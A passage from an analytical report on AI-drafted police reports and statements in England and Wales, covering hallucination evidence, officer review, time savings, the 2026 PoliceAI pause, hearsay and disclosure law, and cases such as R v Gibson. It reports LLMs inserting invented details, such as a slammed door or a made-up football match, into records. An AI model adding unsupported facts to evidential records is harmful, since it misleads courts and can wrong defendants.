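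These figures describe the quality of the writing, not its accuracy. The evaluation gives examples of hallucinations from the error log but no rate. The researchers found that the developers had removed most of the hallucinations as the pilot went on. Current LLMs also stick to their sources much better than those available during the pilot, so the log is a poor guide to how often a tool would hallucinate today, though it is more useful for showing what hallucinations look like.

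Axon's own study has a similar limitation. Axon had 24 outside experts assess 120 reports, with two experts per report. The experts didn't know which reports Draft One had helped to write, which was a sensible precaution against prejudice. According to a summary that Walley and Glasspoole-Bird quote, Draft One's reports had better terminology and coherence, and were about as complete, neutral and objective as those by officers alone. But none of these measures is a count of false statements, and a plausible invention could make a report seem more coherent and complete.

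Calder and colleagues identify 17 risks and give 42 examples of how they could affect a case. They do not estimate how often any of these would occur, so their work is best read as a list of risks to measure. They note that there is no agreed way to test police LLMs, and cite a review of 445 general LLM tests that found many did not validly measure what they were supposed to.

They also argue that there is no "ground truth" for tasks such as summarising, because people disagree about what makes a good summary. This is true of style and emphasis, but less so of facts. If a recording survives, a listener can usually check whether the witness gave a time for the threat. So error rates are missing partly because nobody has measured them. Prosecutors in King County, Washington, complained in 2024 that Axon did not track its error rate or how many errors officers had corrected.

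### Do officers catch the errors?

Suppliers and police forces nearly always answer concerns about errors by saying that an officer reviews every draft. How much that review helps depends on automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too much and stop looking for its mistakes. Psychologists have documented it among pilots and doctors. Nobody appears to have published an experiment measuring how many errors police officers catch in AI drafts. The Essex ethics committee advised the force to look further into the risk and to record how often officers edit drafts. It also suggested that officers use Draft One only intermittently, perhaps in alternate months.

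The best-known failure of review comes from King County, where prosecutors told police in September 2024 that they would accept no AI-assisted reports. Their memo, published by GeekWire, mentions "an otherwise excellent report" that referred to an officer who had not been at the scene. The memo does not explain the error, but a name heard over the police radio could cause one like it. The prosecutors thought a reviewing officer could easily miss such an error because she has so much material to check before a deadline. If she then swore in court that the report was accurate, the defence could prove her wrong, and she would have no saved draft to show that the AI had made the mistake.

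Axon replied that officers must edit, review and approve every report. That requirement makes officers responsible for errors, but it does not show how likely they are to find them. The memo is only one example, from prosecutors who had already decided against the technology, so it cannot establish how often officers miss errors.

Hertfordshire's officers took checking seriously, and they had plenty to correct. ADA's drafts included everyone the witness had named, even people with no connection to the offence, and put events in the wrong order. Walley and Glasspoole-Bird thought a diligent officer might rework half the text in their example. A bad draft like this may be safer than a good one, because the officer stays suspicious and is more likely to notice errors. One interviewee warned that it becomes "very easy to stop doing that human check" once the automation seems sound.

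Draft One has an optional setting that plants obvious errors in each draft, which the officer must correct before continuing. The sheriff's office in Summit County, Utah, considered the setting essential, but found that it reduced the time Draft One saved and decided not to keep the software. In Heber City, the setting was turned off, and the police chief had not known it existed. Planted errors are a good way to make officers read the draft, but they don't make anyone compare it with the recording, so an officer who spots the obvious errors may still miss a plausible one.

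Simon Thorne, a computing lecturer, argues in Police Professional's *Why police have been told to pause their use of AI* (2026) that reading a document and finding it reasonable is a much weaker safeguard than checking it against the evidence. The officer on the doorstep could reread her report several times without noticing anything wrong with the slammed door. To catch the error, she would have to remember the gust of wind or watch the video. Watching an hour of video takes about an hour, which could use up all the time the tool was supposed to save.

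### Does it save time?

Police who use these tools often say they save a lot of time. In KPCW's *Heber City police using AI for live translation, report writing* (2026), Heber City's chief said a report that used to take an hour now takes about ten minutes. One of his sergeants estimated that he saved six to eight hours a week. Axon advertises an 82% reduction in report-writing time in Fort Collins, Colorado, but this figure comes from officers' own estimates, according to Proof News' *Can AI Replace Cops' Work?*.

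Ian Adams, a criminologist and former police officer, expected AI to save time but distrusted the 82% figure. He ran a randomised trial of Draft One with a police lieutenant in Manchester, New Hampshire, and several other researchers. They published their plan in advance so that they could not choose a favourable measure afterwards. *No Man's Hand* (Adams, Barter and colleagues, 2024) found no improvement in how fast officers wrote reports.

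Police in Anchorage, Alaska, came to a similar conclusion after a three-month trial. Their deputy chief said that reviewing the drafts used up some of the time saved by generating them, according to the digital rights group EFF. In Hertfordshire, ADA produced a draft statement in two or three minutes, but officers spent an extra 18.5 minutes on the average incident, according to the force's data. That would add between 43 and 67 minutes to a shift. The sample was small, the officers were still learning to use an unfinished tool, and the longer interviews may have been more thorough. These results cast doubt on the promised savings, but newer versions may save time.

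The estimates probably differ from the measurements because an officer notices when a page of text appears in eight seconds but may not add up the minutes she spends correcting it. Adams, whom the ACLU quotes, points to similar results elsewhere. For example, AI tools that write doctors' notes saved a useful but modest amount of time, about 13 minutes for every eight hours of scheduled appointments.

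The benefits also vary between officers. One Hertfordshire officer with dyslexia reported "huge" time savings and found it easier to build rapport with witnesses when he did not have to type. Experienced writers gained less because they spent longer bringing the draft up to their standard. But the officers who most need help with writing may also find it hardest to spot errors in a fluent draft.

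LLMs may save more time when they search through evidence. A major crime team in Essex reported a 90% time saving compared with reviewing footage by hand. This is also an estimate, but a more believable one, because watching hours of video is slow. The head of Longeye, a startup that sells tools for searching evidence, told Axios that about 70% of investigators lack the time to review all the digital evidence they collect. He advises police to use a chatbot to find the important moment in a recording, and then to take the recording itself to court. He has a product to sell, but the advice is good, because the court would hear the suspect's own words instead of relying on the LLM's wording. The main remaining risk is that the search misses something, perhaps a moment that would have helped the defence.

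### Reports written by people

Police reports were unreliable long before LLMs. Officers forget things, mishear them and write up incidents hours later from a few notes. They reuse stock phrases, and some of them lie. A Hertfordshire officer admitted that when a witness talked quickly, his typing always lagged behind and he might have missed some of what she said. A Heber City sergeant thought Draft One's reports contained more detail than he would have remembered.

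A draft based on a recording has an advantage over an officer's own report because it can preserve a remark that the officer forgot or would have preferred to leave out. If AI drafts contained fewer false statements than officers' own reports, refusing to use them would be hard to justify. A fair comparison would have to check both kinds of report against the same recordings, and nobody seems to have published one on a useful scale. The absent officer in King County and the frog in Utah show that AI drafts can contain errors, but they don't show that AI drafts are wrong more often than officers' reports.

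Officers' errors and LLMs' errors also differ in ways that matter to a court. If an officer wrongly remembers a slammed door, a lawyer can ask where she was standing and whether she saw the man touch it. If an LLM added the slam, she may have no memory of it to question, or only one that the draft gave her. A widely used tool can also repeat the same mistake in many police forces, whereas an officer's bad habits affect her own cases. Before AI, an officer's report and the recording were two partly independent accounts of an incident. When an LLM writes the report from the recording, their agreement is much weaker evidence that either is complete.

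### The 2026 pause

In June 2026, Alex Murray, the head of PoliceAI, the new national centre for AI in policing, told forces in England and Wales to pause some of this work. IBTimes UK's *UK Police Were Found Using AI in Court Statements* (2026) reported the instruction on 8 June, citing the *Financial Times*. Several forces had started using commercial AI tools in criminal justice work before anyone had fully assessed them. They were using the tools to turn officers' interviews into court statements and to help prepare disclosure documents, according to VinciWorks' *Police told to hit pause on AI-generated court statements*. Murray wanted any technology in this field to be reliable "beyond reasonable doubt".

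The pause does not cover every use of an LLM by the police, although some headlines made it sound like a general ban. Murray confirmed only that PoliceAI had in some cases told forces to stop until they had completed proper assessments and put safeguards in place. Police Professional still described the pause as current on 25 August, and nobody appears to have announced its end since.

PoliceAI opened on 10 June with £75 million in funding over three years. Its first projects include pilots in up to ten forces to test tools that sort and summarise digital evidence and help with disclosure, according to Science & Technology in Policing's *Launch of PoliceAI* (2026). It also plans to use AI to transcribe emergency calls. Police Professional reports that PoliceAI is also developing tools to prepare and check case files. The government hopes PoliceAI's work will free up the equivalent of 3,000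 officers.

A national centre is better placed than 43 separate forces to test these tools, and the pause suggests that Murray takes the risk of errors seriously. But the evidence pilots run through 2026 and 2027, and PoliceAI intends to extend the tools to every force in 2027, which leaves little time to find out how often the tools make errors.

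## Does the presumption apply to an AI-written police record?

The question usually does not arise, because someone has signed the record. A court then treats the text as the signer's account and has no reason to ask whether a computer was working. The presumption could matter if the prosecution offered unsigned text as evidence produced by a computer rather than as a person's account, but no court in England and Wales appears to have decided whether the presumption would apply. Police and prosecutors also act on AI-written records long before a trial, when the rules of evidence have little or no force.

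Parliament has not legislated for AI-written police records. *United Kingdom*, an overview of AI in criminal justice from Oxford University's Blavatnik School of Government, mentions guidelines from several bodies but no express statutory rules on AI in criminal proceedings. Courts therefore have to rely on Acts from 1967, 1984 and 2003.

### When somebody signs the record

Section 9 of the *Criminal Justice Act 1967* lets a court accept a written statement as if the person who made it had given the same evidence in the witness box. It sets four conditions:

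- the person who made the statement appears to have signed it;
- that person declares in it that it is true to the best of their knowledge and belief, and that they know they could face prosecution for a deliberate falsehood;
- the side relying on it gives the other parties a copy before the hearing;
- no other party objects within the time allowed, which is at least seven days.

The parties can agree to waive the conditions about copies and objections.

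An officer can type her statement, dictate it or accept a draft from an LLM, and once she signs it, it is hers. The prosecution then doesn't need to presume that the LLM was working, just as it doesn't need to presume that her word processor was. Dolan and Hill, both barristers, point out that no rule requires witnesses to write their own statements. Officers routinely and properly write them for other people, for example by taking an account over the phone and reading it back. The contents must reflect the witness's own uninfluenced evidence, and the witness must adopt them as true.

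This is better for a defendant than the Horizon cases in one respect, because a named person has vouched for the facts. If the defence objects to the statement, the prosecution normally has to call that person, and a lawyer can question her about what she saw. The court can also require her to attend on its own initiative. According to the CPS's *Admitting Evidence Under Sections 9 and 10 Criminal Justice Act 1967*, even an agreed statement is not conclusive, and a party who has agreed to it can still argue about its value.

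But the signature can hide the LLM's role, because section 9 does not require a statement to disclose that an LLM drafted it. If the officer at the doorstep signs a report in which the man slams the door, his lawyer sees what looks like an ordinary eyewitness account. Defence lawyers often agree to statements that look uncontroversial, so hers may be read out in court without anybody questioning her. The declaration of truth gives limited protection. It exposes her to prosecution only for things she knew to be false or did not believe, so she can sign honestly if she has read the draft and come to believe it.

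A lawyer who does spot the sentence has a good objection unrelated to computers. The CPS's *Hearsay* guidance explains that section 9 makes a statement admissible only to the extent that the same evidence would be admissible as oral testimony. An officer who never saw the door close cannot testify that the man slammed it. The Oklahoma sergeant would have a similar difficulty in England, because the car colour in his draft came from another officer and he did not remember it. But somebody first has to notice that the signer did not know the fact herself, which is not apparent from a fluent draft.

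Witnesses can refresh their memory from an earlier document, and police officers often do. If the defence cross-examines an officer about that document, section 120 of the Criminal Justice Act 2003 can make it evidence of what it states. A lawyer who challenges one AI-written sentence may therefore end up putting the rest of the report before the jury.

Civil courts have a stricter rule than section 9, which requires only a signature and a declaration. In civil cases, a witness statement must be in the witness's own words. The law firm Reed Smith's article *a i believe that the facts stated in this witness statement* describes a case in which the court could not be sure that some statements met this requirement and decided to treat them cautiously. The firm warns that once AI has helped with a statement, a court may be unable to separate "cosmetic assistance from substantive influence". A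 court may have the same difficulty with a police statement.

### R v Gibson

On 22 September 2026 the Court of Appeal gave judgment in *R v Gibson*, a case about a statement that Copilot had written. Jerome Gibson had pleaded guilty to inflicting grievous bodily harm, threatening someone with a blade and two offences of damaging property. He asked for permission to appeal against his sentence of 44 months in prison. One of his grounds was that a police officer had used AI to prepare a victim personal statement, which describes how a crime has affected the victim, and that the prosecution had relied on it.

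Dolan and Hill reproduce the officer's instructions to Copilot. The officer uploaded a transcript of the victim's interview and asked for "the most impactful victim personal statement possible". The statement was to focus on the offence involving the knife while also describing the wider abuse, and to meet "the higher harm category for sentencing". The officer included part of the sentencing guideline and told Copilot that its goal was "to achieve the highest sentence" and to make "a judge or reader weep when reading". Sentencing guidelines tie the length of a sentence partly to the level of harm, so the officer started with the sentence they wanted and asked for a description of suffering that would justify it.

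The appeal judges called this "deplorable". They said the police must never produce any kind of witness statement "in this way", and that nobody should rely on such a statement in a criminal case. By then the officer was off frontline duties and under investigation over this case and others.

Gibson still lost on this ground. The statement drew on what the victim had said, but it read like advocacy, and the sentencing judge had recognised that. The judge had relied on only two facts from it, that Gibson had worn a balaclava and that the victim had feared he meant to kill her. The victim had said both in her interview, so Copilot had not invented them. The Court of Appeal concluded that the statement had not increased the sentence.

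That seems the right result, but it was partly luck. The officer had asked for a tear-jerker, and the judge could tell. A false sentence in a plain, well-organised statement would have been much harder to notice. There was also an interview to compare the statement with.

The meaning of "in this way" is not entirely clear. On a broad reading, no officer may give an interview transcript to an LLM and ask for a witness statement, which is more or less what Hertfordshire's ADA was built to do. On a narrow reading, the court condemned only instructions designed to inflate the sentence. Dolan and Hill take the narrow view, writing that the court objected to an officer corrupting the evidence and that AI "happened to be the mechanism". Their reading is more natural, given how much of the case depended on the prompt. But the officer's conduct was so bad that the court did not need to define proper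 use of an LLM, so a defence lawyer could still argue for the broad reading.

### R v FGD

In *R v FGD* (2026), which the Court of Appeal decided in June, the complainant in a rape trial had used AI to prepare for cross-examination, without any involvement by the police. The complainant was the only prosecution witness. A download of their phone contained a summary of their account of the night, followed by 24 questions a defence lawyer was likely to ask, with suggested answers. English law forbids coaching witnesses, and the trial judge stopped the case because he thought a fair trial had become impossible.

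The Court of Appeal reversed his decision and ordered a retrial. The complainant's main evidence was a police interview, apparently recorded years before they turned to AI, so the coaching could have affected only their answers in cross-examination. The judges also noted that everything the AI had told the complainant was on record for the jury to see, whereas ordinary coaching happens in private. The court suggested that police chiefs, the CPS and the rule committee consider how to regulate AI in criminal proceedings.

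The court treated the AI as an outside influence on a witness, and nobody suggested presuming that it had worked properly. That may be the most useful way to think about an officer who reads an AI draft before she signs it. The court quoted the old authority on coaching, which warns that even an honest witness may alter her account to fit a version that seems better remembered. The court did not compare such an officer to a coached witness, and the comparison is imperfect because a draft report does not rehearse anybody for cross-examination. But the reasons for ordering a retrial would be much weaker if the recording and first draft behind a report no longer existed.

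### Deliberate misuse and honest error

In *Gibson* an officer set out to distort the evidence, and Copilot did more or less as instructed. In *FGD* a witness used AI to rehearse. Neither appeal depended on an AI error, so neither settles what a court should do when a careful officer uses an approved tool, reads the draft in good faith and misses a false sentence.

Two investigations in Derbyshire also concern alleged misuse. In June 2026 the county's police force said it had opened a criminal investigation into whether an officer had perverted the course of justice by using AI to create evidential material in a number of cases, according to Police Professional's *Officer under criminal investigation over alleged AI-generated evidence* (2026). The force had made no arrests by 15 June, and no outcome seems to have been reported since.

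The other investigation concerns alleged gross misconduct by a senior detective, apparently a different officer. The Independent Office for Police Conduct (IOPC), the police watchdog, began it in August after the force referred the matter. TechSpot reports allegations that the detective used Copilot to formulate policy decisions, assess risk and justify decisions in criminal investigations, and entered sensitive information about cases. Derbyshire had approved Copilot in May 2025 for tasks such as drafting reports, on condition that officers kept operational, sensitive and personal data out of it. Officers could probably draft little of a crime report under that condition. The IOPC had made no finding by 23 October.

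An officer who fabricates evidence can already be prosecuted or dismissed, and a judge can refuse to admit what she wrote. These remedies depend on finding somebody at fault. With an honest error, there may be nobody to blame and no incriminating prompt for the defence to find, but a defendant convicted because of it is just as badly off. The presumption is meant for cases where nobody alleges tampering, so the question of whether it should apply to LLMs matters most for honest errors.

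### When the text itself is the evidence

Suppose the householder at the doorstep described the argument to the officer's camera. An AI tool turned her account into a statement, and she died before signing it. The recording no longer exists, and the prosecution wants to use the statement to prove that the man slammed the door.

The court would first have to decide whose statement it is. Section 115 of the 2003 Act defines a statement as a representation of fact or opinion "made by a person by whatever means". That wording is broad, and a faithful transcript of what the householder said would surely count as her statement. The Court of Appeal set out a test for hearsay in *R v Twist* (2011). A judge identifies the fact that the evidence is meant to prove, then asks whether the communication states that fact and whether one of its maker's purposes was to get somebody to believe it or act on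 it. The householder wanted the officer to believe her, so her account easily meets the test and would be hearsay.

Hearsay is inadmissible unless an exception applies. Section 116 provides one for an identified witness who has died, and it would probably admit what the householder said. But she said nothing about the man slamming the door. The LLM added that sentence, and an LLM is not a person and has no purpose that the law recognises. A prosecutor could argue that the officer who ran the tool made the statement, but that argument is weak if the officer only pressed a button and passed on the result.

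Section 117, the exception for business documents, has the same difficulty. It applies if somebody created or received the document in the course of their work, and if whoever supplied the information had personal knowledge of it. An AI-written record meets the first condition because an officer receives it at work. If a document was prepared for a criminal investigation, the witness must also be unavailable, for instance because she has died, or be someone who could not be expected to remember the matter. The CPS gives police officers' notes as an example of such a document.

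The extra conditions might not apply to some police records. The LCCSA's *West Midlands Probation Board v Darren French* (2008), a case note from an association of London criminal solicitors, reports a ruling that a prisoner's release licence was not prepared for criminal proceedings or an investigation. A prosecutor might argue the same about an AI transcript of an emergency call, because the police need the transcript to send help.

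The invented sentence should not be admissible under section 117, because nobody with personal knowledge supplied it, but a judge may not know that it was invented. The CPS describes admission under the section as generally automatic, and the Court of Appeal has held that a judge can infer from a document itself that it meets the conditions. An LLM-written document may appear to meet them even when it does not.

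Section 117 allows a judge to exclude a statement whose reliability is doubtful because of how the document was created. This is probably the most direct way to challenge an LLM's work under the hearsay rules, although the CPS notes that the test favours admission.

As a last resort, a court can admit hearsay under section 114 if doing so is in the interests of justice. In deciding this, it must consider, among other things, how reliable the evidence appears to be that somebody made the statement, and how hard the statement would be to challenge. Parliament wrote these factors with people in mind, but they are also the right ones to consider for the slammed door.

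### Section 129 and mechanical devices

If the text is not a person's statement, section 129, headed *Representations other than by a person*, is probably the relevant provision. It covers a machine's representation of fact that "depends for its accuracy on information supplied (directly or indirectly) by a person". The court can admit such a representation as evidence of the fact only if someone proves that the information was accurate. For example, if a clerk types a car's mileage into a program that values cars, the prosecution has to prove the mileage before it can use the valuation. *Exceptions to the hearsay rule*, guidance from the workplace safety regulator (HSE), explains that evidence that satisfies section 129 is not hearsay.

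In the doorstep report, the information is what the householder said on camera. The prosecution would have to prove that she was right, which is hard now that she is dead. If it had other evidence that proved this, it would have little need for the report.

But section 129 requires proof only of what went into the machine. The prosecution could prove every word of her account, and the LLM could still have added the slammed door. Read literally, the section also excludes the sentences based on her account unless the prosecution proves that the information she gave was accurate, but oddly it seems not to exclude the sentence about the door, which depends on nobody's information. A judge would probably avoid this result by treating the report as a single representation. Still, Parliament evidently had in mind machines that process what people tell them without adding to it.

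The word "indirectly", by contrast, could make section 129 too broad. An LLM's output depends on the enormous amount of human writing in its training data. If all of that writing counted as information indirectly supplied by people, nobody could prove it accurate, and section 129 would exclude everything an LLM wrote. A court would probably confine the section to information about the case.

Section 129(2) preserves "the presumption that a mechanical device has been properly set or calibrated". It is there because a machine's settings are a kind of information supplied by a person. For example, a machine that prints the time relies on whoever set its clock. Without this subsection, the prosecution might have to prove that every such setting was correct.

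A prosecutor could argue that an LLM is a device with settings, since its supplier chooses its instructions and how random its choice of words is. The argument is weak because there is no agreed way to calibrate an LLM for police reports, as there is for a scale, which can be adjusted until it gives the right reading for a known weight. Even if the supplier chooses every setting sensibly, the LLM can still invent a detail such as a slammed door. The wording about settings and calibration is also narrower than the general common-law presumption that a computer was working properly.

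Cases on breath machines show that official approval can strongly support a presumption of reliability. According to vLex's *Challenging the breath testing and breath analysis devices*, a digest of drink-driving cases, the law presumes that an *approved* device is reliable. In *Fearnley v DPP*, a driver had to produce evidence that the machine was running something other than the specified software before the prosecution had to prove anything about it. Ministers approve breath machines by type, so there is at least a record of the software a machine should be running. Report-writing LLMs have no comparable approval.

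That leaves the general presumption, and there is a reasonable argument that it applies. Courts state it as a presumption about computers, an LLM runs on a computer, and the CPS's guidance on computer records makes no exception for software that writes prose.

The better argument is probably that the presumption should not apply to an AI-written police record. The House of Lords treated a breath machine's reading as real evidence because it came from a measuring device, but an LLM does not measure anything. Its report is a set of assertions about what people did, based on what other people said. No court appears to have ruled on whether the presumption applies. Even if a court ruled that it did, that would not prove that the man touched the door, though a jury might take "working properly" to mean "accurate".

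Whether the report counts as a person's statement or a machine's representation also affects the defendant's other protections. If the evidence is hearsay, section 124 lets the defence attack the credibility of the absent witness. Under section 125, the judge must stop a jury trial if the case rests on hearsay so unconvincing that a conviction would be unsafe. Neither section was written for a machine's representation. A defendant who persuades the court that an LLM wrote the report might therefore lose some safeguards.

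### The power to exclude unfair evidence

Section 78 of the *Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984* avoids most of these puzzles. A court can refuse prosecution evidence if, in all the circumstances, admitting it would make the proceedings so unfair that the court ought not to. The circumstances include how the police obtained the evidence. The section applies whether the text is a signed statement, hearsay or the output of a machine, and the defence does not have to prove a malfunction. The defence would have a strong application if it could argue that the only evidence of the slammed door is one sentence in an AI-written report, that the police no longer have the recording, and that nobody can tell where the sentence came from.

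A challenge under section 78 might still fail, because the section gives judges discretion. A student guide, Oxford University Press' *Chapter 4 Key facts checklists*, notes that no rule requires a court to exclude evidence simply because somebody obtained it improperly or unfairly. *FGD* suggests that appeal judges would often rather let the jury hear about a problem and make allowance for it. This approach is sensible when the jury can see what the AI wrote and compare it with an earlier account, but much less so when the jury has only the finished report.

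The defence also has to know there is something to object to. In 1995 the Law Commission offered section 78, which lets judges exclude prosecution evidence that would make a trial unfair, as a safeguard. Judges had this power throughout the Horizon prosecutions, but courts still convicted hundreds of people.

### Decisions before or outside a trial

A false statement in an AI-written police record can do a lot of harm even if it never reaches a jury. To arrest someone without a warrant, an officer generally needs reasonable grounds to suspect an offence and to believe that the arrest is necessary. The officer can rely on information that would be inadmissible in court. In *O'Hara v Chief Constable of the Royal Ulster Constabulary* (1996), the House of Lords held that information from other people can justify a suspicion even if it later turns out to be wrong. An AI summary stating that a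 man tried to strangle his partner could therefore justify his arrest, although an officer who knew that the tool often exaggerated would have weaker grounds.

The rules of evidence affect charging decisions indirectly, because a prosecutor has to predict what a court will accept. To bring a charge, she normally needs enough evidence for a realistic prospect of conviction. The CPS tells prosecutors to consider hearsay at every review of the evidence and to record any risk that a court will exclude it. But a prosecutor who receives a signed statement has no obvious reason to ask whether an LLM was involved. If she saw only ADA's version of the Hertfordshire interview, which includes an attempted strangling, she might well choose a more serious charge than the officer's version would support.

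The rules of evidence are looser at bail hearings. The CPS's list of proceedings where the strict rules apply includes trials and Newton hearings, where a judge hears evidence about disputed facts after a guilty plea, but it does not include bail hearings. Courts have long decided bail on what the police tell them. They must still weigh the quality of that information and let the defendant answer it, but a defendant who learns of an alleged threat from a summary minutes before the hearing may be able to do little more than deny it.

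At sentencing, a defendant who has pleaded guilty but disputes the facts can ask for a Newton hearing, where the hearsay rules apply in full.

These rules do not apply outside criminal proceedings. When West Midlands Police supported a ban on Maccabi Tel Aviv's fans by citing a match that Copilot had made up, nobody had to prove the match to a criminal court's standard or rely on the presumption. But a public body still has to act rationally and fairly, and a court can quash its decision if it does not. In an asylum case, *E v Home Secretary* (2004), the Court of Appeal held that a mistake of fact can be enough if it contributed materially to the decision, the person affected was not responsible for it, and the true position is uncontentious and objectively verifiable. The invented match clearly meets the last condition. An invented remark in a private conversation would probably fail it,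 because the police and the person concerned would still dispute what she had said.

The Data Protection Act 2018 also requires the police to keep personal data accurate and, as far as possible, to distinguish facts from personal assessments. An LLM blurs that distinction if it adds an intention the witness never mentioned. Investigators must also pursue reasonable lines of inquiry whether they point towards or away from a suspect. In a doubtful case, that ought to include playing the recording. These duties are useful, but a person who invokes them after an arrest has already been detained.

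They also assume that a record gives the real reasons for a decision. In *O'Hara* the Lords held that the suspicion must exist in the arresting officer's own mind. An officer who decides first and then asks an LLM to justify the decision, as the Derbyshire detective allegedly did, may record better reasons than the ones she acted on. A court reviewing the arrest would then assess a suspicion she had not held.

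## Can a defendant discover and challenge an error in an AI-written record?

A defendant can sometimes discover and challenge an error, usually because the original recording still exists. In England and Wales, she has a fairly strong claim to the recording and a weaker one to the prompt and the first draft. The police have no clear duty to tell her that they used an LLM.

To trace a false sentence to its origin and prove it false, she may need all of the following:

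| What she needs | What it could show | Does she get it in England and Wales? |
|---|---|---|
| Notice that the police used an LLM | That there is something to check | The law imposes no general duty. Some forces declare it, as Hertfordshire did. |
| The source recording | What people said and did | Usually, if she pleads not guilty and the police still have it. |
| The prompt | Whether the officer steered the result | No rule mentions prompts. She has a good argument if somebody saved it. |
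| The first draft | Which sentences the LLM wrote | Probably, if it differs from the signed statement and somebody saved it. |
| The edits | What the officer added, removed or missed | No rule requires police to track them. She can infer them by comparing the first draft with the final text. |
| The software version | Whether an expert can test the same system | No rule requires police to record it. |
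| Known faults | Whether the tool has made similar errors before | Only if the prosecution has the information or has a reason to look for it. |
| Someone to interpret the records | What they mean for her case | She has to find an expert, and pay or get legal aid. |

Notice matters most, because a defendant who doesn't suspect that AI was used won't ask for the prompt. Police chiefs committed to transparency in the NPCC's *Covenant for Using Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Policing* (2023), but a defendant cannot enforce a general principle. *Police officer being investigated ‘for using AI to create evidential material’* (Murphy-Johns, 2026) reported that, after the allegations about a Derbyshire officer in June 2026, the CPS was contacting defence teams and courts that the conduct might have affected. This gave some notice, but only after an allegation of misconduct. If an honest officer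 uses an approved tool and misses an error, there will probably be no investigation to alert anyone.

### The duties under the 1996 Act

The Criminal Procedure and Investigations Act 1996 governs disclosure. Parliament passed it after repeated failures to reveal helpful material had contributed to miscarriages of justice. The Ministry of Justice's *Criminal Procedure and Investigations Act 1996 (section 23(1)) Code of Practice* (2020) sets out what the police must do, in four main steps:

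1. Investigators record any relevant information that does not yet exist in a durable form.
2. They keep relevant material, including material they generated themselves.
3. A disclosure officer lists the relevant material that the prosecution does not plan to use, known as unused material, on a schedule.
4. The prosecutor gives the defence the schedule of non-sensitive items, together with any item that might reasonably be considered capable of undermining the prosecution's case or helping the defence.

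Material counts as relevant if it has some bearing on the offence, the people under investigation or the surrounding circumstances, unless it could not possibly affect the case. The CPS tells investigators who are unsure to err on the side of recording and keeping material. The test for disclosure is stricter, so the defence may see a document listed on the schedule without receiving the document itself. The defence can ask a court to order disclosure under section 8 of the Act if it has reasonable cause to believe that the prosecution is holding back something that should be disclosed.

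The Code protects source recordings fairly well. It specifically requires police to keep footage of the incident and recordings of interviews. Disclosure officers and prosecutors must also presume that such recordings are likely to meet the disclosure test, although they can decide otherwise after considering them.

But for less serious offences, the police need not prepare a schedule if they expect a guilty plea, although they must still reveal anything they know of that might help the defence at an early stage. Police reports often matter most in these cases. Ferguson (2025), in *Generative Suspicion and the Risks of AI-Assisted Police Reports*, makes this point about minor American cases, where there is little investigation beyond the report.

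The defence may also receive a transcript instead of the recording. The Code leaves this choice to the disclosure officer, who must certify that the transcript is a true record. If speech recognition software missed the word "never", a lawyer would need the audio to discover the omission.

The police don't have to keep the recording forever. After a conviction, they must keep relevant material for at least six months, or until the defendant's release from custody if that is later, and longer if an appeal or a Criminal Cases Review Commission review is under way by then. Many Horizon defendants waited more than a decade for evidence that the software was faulty. Someone fined on the basis of an AI-written statement could learn two years later that the tool was faulty and find that the police have lawfully deleted the footage.

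### Do prompts and discarded drafts count?

The Code does not mention AI, and no court appears to have decided whether it covers prompts or AI drafts. Its wording suggests that it often covers them.

An investigator generates the prompt, and it can be clearly relevant to the case. In *Gibson*, the most damaging evidence about how the officer had produced the victim statement was the prompt asking for one that would achieve the highest sentence. Even a neutral prompt can matter. Before Draft One writes a report, the officer has to enter the type of incident, the severity of the charge and whether she made an arrest, according to Axon's *Draft One User Guide* (2026). If she selects a violent crime, the model starts with her conclusion about what happened, and the defence may reasonably want to know whether that affected how it described an ambiguous scuffle.

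The argument for keeping first drafts is stronger. The Code requires police to keep draft witness statements "where their content differs from the final version". HSE's *Investigation*, guidance for workplace safety inspectors, reproduces a 2003 reminder that this rule applied to their drafts too. The wording does not require a person to have written the draft. If an LLM wrote that the man slammed the door and the officer deleted the sentence before signing, the two versions differ and she should keep both.

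The Code makes an exception for purely ancillary items with no independent significance, such as duplicates. An officer who signs an LLM's draft unchanged could argue that it is a duplicate she may discard. The better view is that the draft has independent significance, because it shows whether the officer or the LLM chose the words, which the defence would want to know.

If the software does not save drafts, an officer can easily break this duty by accident. The duty falls on the investigator, not the supplier, so she may have to save a copy of the draft before she closes the window. Few officers are likely to think of this unless their force tells them to.

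Keeping a draft does not guarantee that the defence will see it. The Code lists items presumed likely to meet the disclosure test. The list includes notes on which an officer bases a later statement, but not draft statements. An AI draft might count as such a note. If it does not, a prosecutor who reads a schedule entry such as "draft statement" may see no reason to look further.

### Draft One's disappearing drafts

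In July 2025 the EFF published an investigation of the records Draft One leaves, based on Axon's manuals and documents from dozens of police agencies. It found that Draft One saved neither the draft it generated nor any later version. The officer copied the text into her report, and the draft disappeared when she closed the window. After that, only she could tell her sentences from the LLM's, and only from memory. If she had generated several drafts from one recording, nobody could compare them.

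Draft One's logs showed little more than that an officer had requested a draft and signed the declaration. Police in Lafayette, Indiana, could not produce a list of their AI-assisted reports. The sheriff's office in Palm Beach County, Florida, found more than 3,000 from about four months, because it put a disclosure at the bottom of each and could search for "Draft One". Police in Frederick, Colorado, struggled to find theirs until Axon, which was tracking them internally, exported the data.

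The Frederick documents also included the kind of fault record a defendant would want. Axon had told the department about a bug that let officers bypass, on at least three occasions, a safeguard meant to stop them submitting drafts unread. If a supplier told police in England about a similar bug, a prosecutor would have to consider disclosing it in any case it might have affected. If the supplier told nobody, the Code would help only if the officer in charge had some reason to believe that the supplier held relevant material. The disclosure officer should then invite the supplier to keep it. But the Code does not require speculative enquiries, and the Horizon cases showed how easily a supplier's fault records can stay out of court.

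At a roundtable, a senior product manager at Axon said that Draft One deliberately does not keep drafts, because "the last thing we want to do is create more disclosure headaches" for police and prosecutors. Another Axon employee compared Draft One to a word processor, arguing that nobody expects an officer to save every version of a report. According to Axon's user guide, storing drafts only in the browser also prevents copies of reports from accumulating outside a department's own records system.

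The EFF campaigns against AI-written police reports, but its main finding hardly depends on its opinions, because an Axon employee confirmed it. The EFF also has a good reply to the comparison between Draft One and a word processor, which is that an officer typing alone produces one account, while Draft One produces a text that the officer then edits. The comparison is even weaker in England, because the Code requires officers to keep drafts of witness statements that differ from the final version, even if they typed them in a word processor.

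Axon has since added a report of all Draft One use across a department, and it scheduled a feature for December 2025 that lets a department keep the original AI draft and download it later. The feature is off by default and saves only the first, unedited text, so a lawyer can compare that text with the final report but cannot see the versions in between. Draft One also does not store details that the officer typed or dictated before it wrote the draft, although the log shows whether the officer provided any.

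Departments can now let officers generate a report from spoken or typed notes alone, without any recording. The notes are then the only source material, and the software does not keep them. The defence could read the LLM's first draft but could not check it against the officer's notes.

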